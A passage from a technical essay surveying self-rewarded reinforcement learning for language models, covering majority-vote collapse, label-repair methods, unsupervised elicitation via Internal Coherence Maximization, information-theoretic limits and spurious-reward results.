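He et al. found that the number of training problems strongly affects whether a run collapses, which suggests that the signal alone does not decide when collapse happens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes using random subsets of DAPO with between 32 and 16,384 problems, and every run lasted 600 steps of 32 problems each. The model collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 128 or fewer. When they repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 and always collapsed with 512.

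They attribute the difference to localised overfitting. With few problems, the model can become certain about each one without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 for 32 problems and about twice that for 512, which fits this explanation.

Collapse varied with the number of problems, which supports the setup view, but in the opposite direction from what Wilson and colleagues expect. They expect trouble when training returns to the same questions until the model's errors accumulate, and they recommend fresh and varied ones. Yet the model stayed stable in the 32-problem run, where it saw each problem 600 times, and collapsed in the 16,384-problem run, where it saw each problem about once. Small runs probably stop changing the model once the rollouts agree on every problem, as happened in the test-time runs by Shafayat and colleagues,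 while a large supply of fresh questions keeps producing disagreement and therefore updates. If so, small sets are safe because training ends early, whether or not the errors cancel.

In the other, more surprising result supporting this view, He et al. picked 32 DAPO problems on which the starting model's most common answer was wrong and received more than 40% of 64 votes, then trained the model on only those problems. One or two of the most common answers matched the gold labels in the early steps, and none did after step 100. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two competitions it had not trained on.

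In a smaller test, they trained separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right.

This is consistent with Wilson's account, since nearly all of the change on a question comes from updates made for other questions. But the two unseen problems were easy targets, because the model had already gone from wrong to right on both when it trained on them directly. Some gains also need no correct labels. In Wilson and colleagues' gold-label run, the share of answers from which a program could extract a final result rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. A model can learn to finish its solution and state the result in the expected place from almost any reward that ignores answers without a result.

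### Frozen labels against live ones

If rewriting the labels at every step causes collapse, keeping them fixed should prevent it. In the first version of their paper, Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote on every DAPO problem, then used those stored labels throughout training. Training became much more stable and ended with accuracy comparable to what votes taken during training had reached. They concluded that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and can contribute to instability.

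Wilson and colleagues reached nearly the opposite recommendation, that labels should come from the current model. They took the answers that Qwen3-4B-Base produced after 20 steps of training on live votes and relabelled them with the untrained model's majority answers. These frozen labels were right on 33% of questions, against 35% for the live ones. But they delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for live labels, and misdirection rose from 0.24 to 0.29.

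Both results can hold because they cover different timescales. Wilson measured a single update early in a healthy run, when a weaker update mostly slows learning. Shafayat's result concerns long runs, where frozen labels have an advantage that a single update cannot reveal. Live votes give full reward to a model that answers 1 to every question, whereas frozen labels reward it only on questions whose stored answer is 1.

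The 63% may also overstate the loss. The answers in Wilson's test came from a model that had followed live votes for 20 steps, which moved it away from the old labels wherever the two disagreed. A model trained on frozen labels from the start would have moved toward them, so its answers would probably match them more often.

Frozen labels still do not get close to gold ones. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared them on Qwen3-4B-Base, averaging accuracy over six mathematics and science benchmarks. Accuracy was 38.0% before training, 42.2% with live votes, 43.1% with frozen labels and 51.4% with gold labels. On a second training set of 5,000 synthetic problems, live votes did slightly better than frozen labels.

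Fixed labels alone don't ensure stability either. In the check described earlier, He and colleagues computed the votes once and then made 1,024 updates, and accuracy fell to zero. That run reused old answers as well as old labels, so it never sampled answers from the model as it changed. The stable runs kept the labels fixed but drew fresh answers at every step. *Co-rewarding* uses a slowly updated teacher, so its labels change but lag behind the model.

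### Three repairs and their gaps

RESTRAIN treats every answer the model gave as a possible label, weighted by its share of the votes, instead of choosing one winner. On the car question, majority voting gave each 45 a bracket of +0.43 and each 40 a bracket of −0.71. If the weights were exactly proportional to the votes, the brackets would be +0.18 and −0.25, though RESTRAIN's weights differ somewhat because it passes the shares through a Gaussian curve. Training then pushes the model less strongly toward the wrong answer and away from the correct minority answer.

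RESTRAIN has two further rules for dealing with uncertainty. When the most common answer gets fewer than three of 16 votes, it treats all the answers as wrong and makes each one less likely. It also scales each question's update by how consistent the model's answers to that question were before training, and keeps this scale fixed throughout.

Yu and colleagues report an average of 51.0% for Qwen3-4B-Base, 0.4 points below the result with gold labels. Their run stayed stable, while plain majority voting collapsed after about 50 steps. When they used a single majority label again but kept the other two rules, the model ended at 37.5%, slightly worse than before training.

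RESTRAIN nearly matched gold-label training in large part because it did better on the two science benchmarks. Wilson and colleagues point out that on the four mathematics benchmarks it recovered about 80% of the gain from gold labels. RESTRAIN also doesn't correct the confident error on the car question. It still moves the model toward 45, only more slowly, and its scaling rule gives the largest updates to the questions on which the untrained model was most confident, whether or not it was right.

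Accuracy is also sensitive to the settings. It fell sharply when the penalty for uncertain questions was raised from 1 to 2, and when the threshold was raised from three votes to five. Yu and colleagues could compare settings because they had labelled benchmarks, whereas an overseer without an answer key would have to guess which settings work.

CoVerRL (2026), by Pan, Yan, Wang and colleagues, trains a generator and a verifier together to escape what its title calls the consensus trap. This helps if the model judges answers better than it writes them, because its verdicts can then correct a wrong majority. The Countdown experiment by He and colleagues, in which a model graded its own arithmetic, suggests that such verdicts can be fragile. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with one wording of the grading prompt but not with another. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, improving from above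 60% to over 80%.

Training the verifier does not solve the problem when there is no outside check. If its training signal comes from the same model, the verifier can learn to accept the generator's mistakes. In Wilson's terms, that would turn scattered errors into shared ones.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, blame collapse on the tight link between a model's confidence and its reward. When the majority answer is wrong, rollouts that give either the majority answer or the right answer receive the wrong reward. On the car question, five of the eight rollouts gave the majority answer and two gave the right one, so seven received the wrong reward. As the model grows more confident in a wrong answer, more of its rewards go to that answer, which makes it more confident still.

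One experiment tested how different kinds of reward error affect training by adding them to correct rewards while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on arithmetic problems. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers lowered final accuracy more than failing to reward right ones. Both kinds of error weakened the correct part of the update and added a component nearly at right angles to it, matching the two effects Wilson calls shrinkage and misdirection.

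To counter collapse, the researchers train two models side by side. Each model gives eight answers to a question, and the majority vote counts all 16. The reward combines an all-or-nothing score for matching the majority with the share of the 16 that gave the same answer. The all-or-nothing score gets more weight when agreement is high. When agreement is low, training uses fewer of the majority answers. After training, the researchers merge the two models' weights into one model.

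With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 25.7% to 37.5%, compared with 33.0% for majority voting, 35.3% for *Co-rewarding* and 38.9% for gold labels. Pooling helps when the two models make different mistakes. Here both were versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so they are likely to share any error it picked up in pretraining. If both wrongly answer 45, the pooled vote is wrong with high confidence, and the blend then gives that vote more weight.

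### Twenty steps against a thousand

Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps and analysed the first 20, a period in which collapse would not be expected. The most stable majority-vote run by He and colleagues took about 1,000 steps to collapse. The majority-vote run by Yu and colleagues is a more useful comparison because it used the same model as Wilson's, Qwen3-4B-Base, though on a different set of mathematics problems. It collapsed after about 50 steps.

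Even within those 26 steps, the entropy of the model's output rose sharply after step 15, a phase that Wilson and colleagues do not analyse. Gold-label training also ended with better results on problems outside the training set, even though the individual updates had looked equivalent.

They did test whether errors repeat from one step to the next. If the errors don't repeat, the accumulated error after $T$ steps grows about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. Over steps 3 to 11, the average cosine between the errors of two different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The accumulated error grew as $T^{0.594}$, whereas the same errors with randomly assigned signs grew as $T^{0.540}$. The gap is small, but chance would produce one this large only about once in 200 tries, and the evidence for it strengthened with every step they added.

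The formula for adding vectors gives a rough estimate of how the error would build up over a longer run. If the alignment between steps stayed at 0.03, the accumulated error would be about 11% longer after nine steps than if the errors were unrelated, and about 5.6 times as long after 1,000 steps. By the same calculation, the gold part of the updates, with its alignment of 0.4, would be 20 times as long after 1,000 steps as it would be if its steps were unrelated. The error would grow more slowly than the gold part, and the run would not collapse.

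So the small repetition that Wilson and colleagues measured cannot explain collapse by simply continuing. A model that gives the same answer to every question makes an error that is shared across all of them. This suggests that at some point between step 20 and the crash, errors specific to single questions gave way to errors shared across questions. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a long stream of new questions favours one simple rule, which would explain the change, but the gradient measurements stop too early to confirm it.

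The sweeps by He and colleagues only partly fit the batch account. Larger mini-batches made training more stable, as one would expect if errors cancel only over many examples, although larger mini-batches also mean fewer updates. But sampling more rollouts per question brought collapse sooner, when on Wilson's account the more accurate votes should have helped. Measuring how aligned the errors are throughout a run that collapses would show whether they become shared before accuracy falls or only as it falls. If they become shared first, the setup view would have a cause of collapse that the repairs could address.

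## The view that the model already knows and only needs drawing out

RESTRAIN, *Co-rewarding* and the other repairs are meant to keep a self-reward accurate enough to teach the model something. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, start from the idea that the model may not need much teaching. They argue that a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text, already represents concepts such as mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, but lacks an indication of which concept a task calls for.

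In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained model, judged whether candidate solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. It was right 48% of the time, about as good as a coin toss. After being fine-tuned on labels it had produced itself, it was right 77% of the time. Training used no answer key, so most of that ability must have been in the model from the start.

If the same holds for much more capable models, the overseer of a superhuman model needs only a training signal that points to the right ability, not one that contains the answers. Even if He and colleagues are right that agreement adds no knowledge, that would then matter much less. But the model must already have the ability, and the signal must select that ability and not a similar one.

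### Choosing labels that predict each other

Wen and colleagues call their method Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It takes a set of claims and looks for the true-or-false labelling in which each label is easiest to predict from all the others. For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the mutual predictability is

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)=\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

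ICM computes each term by putting all the other claims and their labels into the prompt as examples, then reading off the probability the model gives to $y_i$. A labelling scores well if it follows a single idea that the model can pick up from the examples.

Marking every claim "true" is also easy to predict, so people add a rule about which labels contradict each other. Two different answers to one problem can't both be right, for instance, and response A can't be both better and worse than response B. If $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts the contradictions, the full score is

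$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)-\mathcal{I}(D),$$

with $\alpha$ initially set to 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (making code pass its checks without doing its job) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

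The table shows scores for four of the 16 possible labellings. The probabilities are invented, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
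| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −322 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The third labelling favours both honesty and cheating on tests, so its labels predict each other badly. The second is as orderly as the first, and only the model's understanding of the word "harmless" lowers its score. With these numbers the all-true labelling scores highest despite its contradictions, because $\alpha$ gives predictability so much weight. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising $U$ left many contradictions, so ICM repairs them directly. When two labels contradict each other, it tries every consistent pair of labels for those claims and keeps the pair with the highest score.

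Thousands of claims have too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step. It usually starts with random labels on eight claims. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions and recomputes the score. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and declines. ICM keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 points 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time at the thousandth. This resembles simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some changes that lower the score early on so that the search doesn't get stuck.

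The search can return to claims it has already labelled, so it can undo early mistakes. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong on one benchmark, accuracy dropped only moderately. After the search, they either fine-tune the pretrained model on the labels or put the labelled claims in its prompt.

### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter one for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. They also tried labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model trained with heavy human supervision.

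| Task | Before training | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Labels from people or an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | about 65% | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on three tasks. On Alpaca it beat human labels, but these came from a single annotator per pair, while the test used the majority of four. The gender task is the closest to supervision beyond human competence, because five human annotators scored only 60% on a sample of the test pairs. But it has an answer key, and the model's advantage lies in statistical cues of style, which may be easier to draw out than a long chain of reasoning.

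The TruthfulQA figure is probably too high. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the work, report that the consistency rule for this benchmark used the gold labels. Answers to a question had to receive the same label if their gold labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't, so one obviously false answer could determine the labels of all the others. The leak probably explains only part of the result, because accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues dropped the rule.

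They also checked whether the models simply tolerate noisy labels. They corrupted gold labels at random until these were only as accurate as ICM's, then tried each set in the prompt. ICM's labels did better. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same when using ICM to infer the preferences of different personas. This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues, who found random errors harmless and patterned ones damaging. But Wilson's group averaged gradients over many questions, whereas a prompt has room for perhaps 160 examples. Random errors in a prompt make it harder to tell what idea the examples should convey, while errors that follow the model's own understanding do not. Fine-tuning on a large set could still turn those patterned errors into shared ones.

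ICM cannot find a concept that the model doesn't associate with the task. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to know about this preference, so ICM did no better than chance. The persona study found a similar limit in a less artificial setting. On a survey of global opinion, ICM's labels did about as well as gold labels overall (71.7% against 71.2%), but they gave no significant gain for the Nigerian and Russian personas and made the Brazilian one worse.

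### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the pretrained model label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained the assistant against this reward model by reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. They trained a second assistant the same way, except that its reward model learned from human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants.

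The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better on those more clear-cut tasks.

Elicitation fell short in some of the reward-model comparisons. ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat 512 human labels by 15.2% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet. It was slightly ahead of 5,000 human labels on Haiku but behind them on Sonnet, the more capable model. On two hard test sets, one chat and one mathematics, most of the reward models were close to random, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The human labels evidently supplied something there that ICM did not draw out.

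*Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier summary of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reported that elicitation beat human supervision for an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The advantage disappeared with a stronger model, which is a concern for a method meant for superhuman models. Wen and colleagues still expect elicitation to beat human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the relevant tasks, but so far their evidence comes from the gender task. They also still want people to write an assistant's principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

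### Coherence as a short description

Why should labels that predict each other be correct? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, answer in terms of data compression. A model that assigns probabilities can serve as a code, in which an answer with probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to write down. Suppose we write down one answer $a_n$ to each question in turn, and the model sees the earlier answers before it codes the next. The coherence of the whole set is minus the total number of bits:

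$$\chi=\sum_n \log_2 P(a_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1}).$$

The most coherent set is therefore the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model.

In their example, a model predicts which sauce someone has with burgers and which with fries. It gives 30% to mayonnaise with both. The other 70% is split equally among the four pairs that combine mustard or something else on the burger with ketchup or something else on the fries, at 17.5% each. On each question alone, mayonnaise is less likely, at 30%, than mustard on the burger or ketchup on the fries, at 35% each. But mayonnaise with both is the most likely pair and takes 1.74 bits to encode, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Choosing answers jointly can therefore select a less likely answer to every question, whereas a majority vote settles each question separately.

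ICM's score is similar, but it measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, not only from the earlier ones. Suppose mayonnaise with both had a probability of only 1% and the other four pairs had 24.75% each. The mayonnaise pair would then take 6.6 bits against 2.0 for any other, so it would rank last on coherence. It would still rank first on mutual predictability, because each mayonnaise answer predicts the other with certainty, while mustard leaves the choice for the fries at 50–50. ICM's score can therefore reward an unlikely set of answers that support each other, which is one reason to ask whether a consistent labelling could be false.

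Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for coherence, but it requires some known answers. Suppose a set of answers takes $B$ bits and agrees with $N$ known answers to questions drawn at random. By their formula, with 95% confidence, its accuracy over all the questions is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2B+5.8}{2N}}.$$

If $B$ is 200, 10,000 known answers guarantee 86% accuracy and 1,000 guarantee 55%, but 200 guarantee nothing. The guarantee is stronger when the code describes the right answers more briefly. Their main theorem shows that, among penalties based on description length, the one whose code comes closest to the true distribution of answers maximises a lower bound on accuracy. They treat a pretrained model as the best such code available.

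The theorem covers only extremely unlikely outcomes. It requires the logarithm of one over the failure probability to be much larger than the description length, so for a 200-bit description the failure probability would have to be far below $2^{-200}$. Qiu and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They also say that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best in practice, and that they have not compared coherence with other penalties.

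An overseer of superhuman work may have no known answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining has already supplied them, since the model's probabilities reflect the vast amount of text it learned from. They therefore conjecture that maximising coherence alone can be equivalent to training with labels. Their argument is heuristic, and it requires the number of unlabelled questions to be comparable to the number of relevant examples in pretraining. They warn that if the questions are concentrated in an area that pretraining barely covered, the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large. Questions beyond human competence are likely to fall in such an area, because few people have written correct answers to them.

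### A cheaper method and its limits

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which parts of ICM account for its gains. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and gold labels each simpler method closed. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of it, depending on the benchmark. Even with meaningless labels, examples show the model the kind of judgment and format wanted. Part of the original gap also came from a formatting slip in Wen and colleagues' prompts, which ended in a space. Llama models tend to predict a number after a space.

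The most useful parts of ICM were the consistency rule and bootstrapping. In bootstrapping, the model labels some claims without help, uses a sample of those labels as examples for labelling more claims, and repeats. Shrivastava and colleagues did this for two rounds and enforced consistency after each. With prompting, this closed 83% to 100% of the gap, and with fine-tuning it closed 91% to 99%, without searching for mutual predictability. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256 on four high-end processors because it rescores all the labels so far at every step.

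These results support the claim that the ability was already in the model, since such crude methods could bring it out. They weaken the claim that ICM finds it through its search, though bootstrapping may raise mutual predictability indirectly by basing each new label on earlier ones. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that matching gold labels on these benchmarks "is not a very high bar".

The bar set by fine-tuning on gold labels also rose by roughly ten points when they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing. They think larger runs teach the model something new, which elicitation by definition does not do. They see no strong reason to expect their methods to draw superhuman knowledge out of very powerful models, because in real uses some consistent and prominent human beliefs are wrong. Their benchmarks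 were also favourable, with balanced labels, clear right answers and no feature more prominent than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these advantages and found no technique that worked reliably.

### Whether fixed weights prevent collapse

ICM breaks the loop that makes majority-vote training collapse. It chooses labels jointly across many questions and keeps the model that scores them fixed during the search. Fine-tuning then uses the finished labels, much like the frozen labels that kept Shafayat and colleagues' runs stable. This might remove the cause of collapse, or it might only stop the process before collapse happens.

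Shrivastava and colleagues' large runs support the less optimistic reading. When they regenerated the labels between training steps, the accuracy of some methods fell to between 50% and 55%, about chance, within one or two passes through the data. Keeping the labels fixed prevented the fall but gave no improvement over the small training sets.

Fixed weights do not guarantee stability either. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM's official code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. On the gender task it peaked near 65% and fell to 60%. The weights did not change in these runs, but each new label depended on earlier ones in the prompt, so early errors could still lead to later ones. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and other researchers reported similar trouble. But one of Wen's co-authors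 had replicated the original findings with separate code on a different model, so the fault may lie in the released code.

Wen and colleagues also saw a form of collapse. Without the consistency rule, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca claim the same label, much like the model that answered 1 to every question. The rule prevents this, but it relies on human knowledge about which answers exclude each other. Although the rule is obvious for a pair of rival responses, an overseer would need a different one for a single long argument with no rival.

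For the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, Wen and colleagues did not keep the scorer fixed. Long production examples don't fit together in one prompt, so they used a variant that fine-tunes the model on part of the labels, relabels the rest, and repeats. At the end of each round, the model also trains on the whole new set. As the procedure is written, each label from the second round on comes from a model that has already trained on that claim's previous label. This is much closer to the self-training loop than the original search is. But the relabelling ends before the assistant's reinforcement learning begins, so unlike a model trained on live votes, the assistant cannot change its own reward.

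Qiu and colleagues saw the same tendency when they optimised coherence without changing the model's weights. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answer 100 school mathematics questions, then repeatedly resampled answers with other answers in the prompt. When they used only the latest answers, some runs collapsed onto a narrow set of responses. They stabilised the process by sampling half of the new answers from the original prompt, which limits drift from the starting point much as a drift penalty does in training. In their best setting, average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but picking the best of 40 fluctuating scores overstates a method's performance.

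They recommend stopping early, when accuracy or readability starts to decline. But Shrivastava and colleagues chose not to report ICM's peak accuracy, because someone using the method without labels would not know when to stop.

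## Whether self-reward adds knowledge

Accuracy usually rises for a while before a self-rewarded run goes wrong, and the three views differ on what the model has gained by then, partly because "knowledge" can mean three things. A model can start reporting reliably what it already represents, as Wen and colleagues' models did when they learned to judge mathematics solutions from their own labels. It can derive a conclusion it had not reached before, as a student derives a theorem from known axioms. Or it can learn a fact that can't be inferred from its training, such as how much rain fell in Lima yesterday.

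On the elicitation view, self-reward only helps a model report answers it already has. On the view that blames the setup, it must also help the model derive some answers it doesn't have. If Wilson and colleagues are right, training on many questions improves skills that the questions share, and those skills then produce right answers where the model used to be wrong. The view that blames the signal leaves room for little beyond reporting, since under Theorem 1 a model ends with the answer it favoured at the start. Self-reward doesn't teach facts on any of the three views. They disagree about whether it helps a model derive answers, and an overseer would need it to do so wherever the model doesn't already have the answer.

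### What the information argument rules out

A short argument seems to show that self-reward can add nothing. Let $X$ be the unlabelled questions, $A$ their true answers and $\theta_0$ the starting weights. A self-rewarded run computes its final weights $\theta_T$ from $\theta_0$, $X$ and some random numbers for sampling, and never uses $A$. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

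$$I(A;\,\theta_T,X)\;\le\;I(A;\,\theta_0,X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With an answer key, $A$ would enter the computation directly and the inequality need not hold.

This is conclusive for facts about the world. Suppose a model's training data end in June and someone asks it who won an election in September. Training on its own votes might raise the share of rollouts naming one candidate from 60% to 100%, but the model would have no more evidence about the result. The questions can contain facts (asking why a treaty failed reveals that it failed), but $X$ appears on both sides, so those facts don't count as knowledge added by the self-reward.

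The inequality is almost uninformative for mathematics. The answer to a well-posed problem follows from the problem, so an observer with unlimited computing power has no uncertainty left to reduce, and both sides are already as large as they can be. Real reasoners have limited computing power, so they can be uncertain about answers that are already determined. The number 8,051 determines its own prime factors, but most people can't name them. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can immediately factor it as 83 × 97. She has received no outside information, but she can now use something that was only implicit before. The argument does not rule out a model doing the same.

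*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) applies the argument to votes, proving that a majority-vote reward carries no more information about whether a rollout is correct than the rollout itself does. This is a weak limit, because for a given question the answer in the rollout already determines whether it is correct. The paper's method, like RESTRAIN, gives minority answers partial credit, but it adds a bonus for those the model wrote confidently. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 19.8% on AIME 2024 with this method, against 15.8% with plain voting. The gain is about one problem in 30, which is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that one self-reward can get more out of a model than another.

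AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how much a program can derive from the rules of a game. It started with random moves in chess, shogi and Go, played against itself, and became stronger than the best earlier programs without seeing a human game. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and in principle determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero needed no further facts. Throughout training, the rules determined which moves were legal, so the program could look ahead correctly from any position. They also determined who had won. AlphaZero's own estimate of a position guided its search, but if it overrated a bad plan, it lost games. The result of a game is an external verifier, so AlphaZero did not train on a self-reward.

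A majority vote on a mathematics problem lacks this check, because only the model applies the rules of algebra.

### The gains from test-time training

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported some of the largest gains from self-reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark without their answers, rewarding agreement with the majority vote over 64 rollouts per problem. The accuracy of that vote rose from 66.4% before training to 85.2% afterwards. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to what training on the gold labels of the same problems achieved. The model had trained on the test questions, but its accuracy also rose on benchmarks it had not trained on.

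Training corrected some majority answers that were wrong, as it did in He and colleagues' runs on AIME 2024, so something learned on some problems must have carried over to others. But other results from Zuo and colleagues suggest that much of the gain had little to do with harder reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the benchmark's five difficulty levels. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. Before training, the model did worse on the easiest problems than on those of middle difficulty, where it scored 36.3%, which would be odd if its trouble were with the mathematics. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072, and training cut them to 624. A model that solved simple problems but kept writing until it reached the limit would produce these numbers.

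The same runs provide a rough test of the claim about facts. GPQA consists of graduate-level, four-option science questions, many of which require scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's GPQA score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while its mathematics scores rose sharply. Larger or more general models gained up to 4.9 points on GPQA. These results are consistent with the information argument but don't establish it, because specialised mathematics models might do badly on science for other reasons.

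### Single attempts and majorities on unseen problems

Wilson and colleagues' result is easier to interpret because they measured the gain on problems outside the training set, the 134 hardest in MATH-500. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. It turned wrong on only three of the other 68 (4.4%). Three of the 134 problems closely matched something in the training set, but leaving them out made little difference.

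Wrong majority answers can become right on problems the model never practised, but the comparison with gold labels shows that this effect was small over the whole benchmark.

| Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, after 20 steps | Gain from majority votes | Gain from gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| Majority of 64 attempts | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |

Majority-vote training gave about 90% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy from gold labels, but about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. The accuracy of the majority answer across 64 attempts rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes and to 0.845 with gold labels. Training on votes mostly brought a single attempt close to the accuracy that many attempts together had before training, which improves reporting rather than adding knowledge. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap with gold labels,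 so the gap probably did not come from sampling noise that larger batches average out.

Better selection could still have raised accuracy considerably. After ten steps, the vote-trained model gave the right answer at least once in 64 attempts on 86% of the hardest problems, but its majority answer was right on only 54%. On roughly a third of these problems, the model produced the right answer but a wrong one got more votes.

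### Gains that need no signal about correctness

Several findings suggest that we can learn little about self-reward even from the single-attempt gains. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Gold labels | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | 27.1 points |
| Agreement with an incorrect answer | 24.1 points |
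| Coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Presence of an answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Rewarding the model by coin toss produced nearly four-fifths of the gain from majority voting. If those runs are comparable, only about six points of the gain can be attributed to the content of the vote.

Training on coin-toss rewards can improve a model even though the brackets in the update should average zero for every answer. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a common cap on how far a training step can move a token's probability. They argue that clipping upsets this balance and pushes the model toward habits it picked up in pretraining. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was reasoning in the style of computer code. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with the same training.

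Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, meaning the benchmark was in the pretraining data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the models, Qwen's reproduction rate was zero, compared with 42% on the AMC and 20% on AIME 2024, which are older competitions.

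They then generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained on these with correct rewards, passing what they took to be the starting model's ceiling. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model. This is good evidence that random rewards teach no arithmetic. However, the rewards they list include no ordinary majority vote, only a version that rewards agreement with a wrong majority answer, so the experiment does not show what self-reward would have done on clean problems.

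Prompt format accounts for another part of the gains. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did much worse when the question came wrapped in the official chat template, a fixed layout that base models have not trained on. Much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning restored the performance the models had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to Shao's paper, reports that an irrelevant prompt beat Qwen's default prompt by 19.4% on MATH-500 with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu conclude that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat changing the prompt alone.

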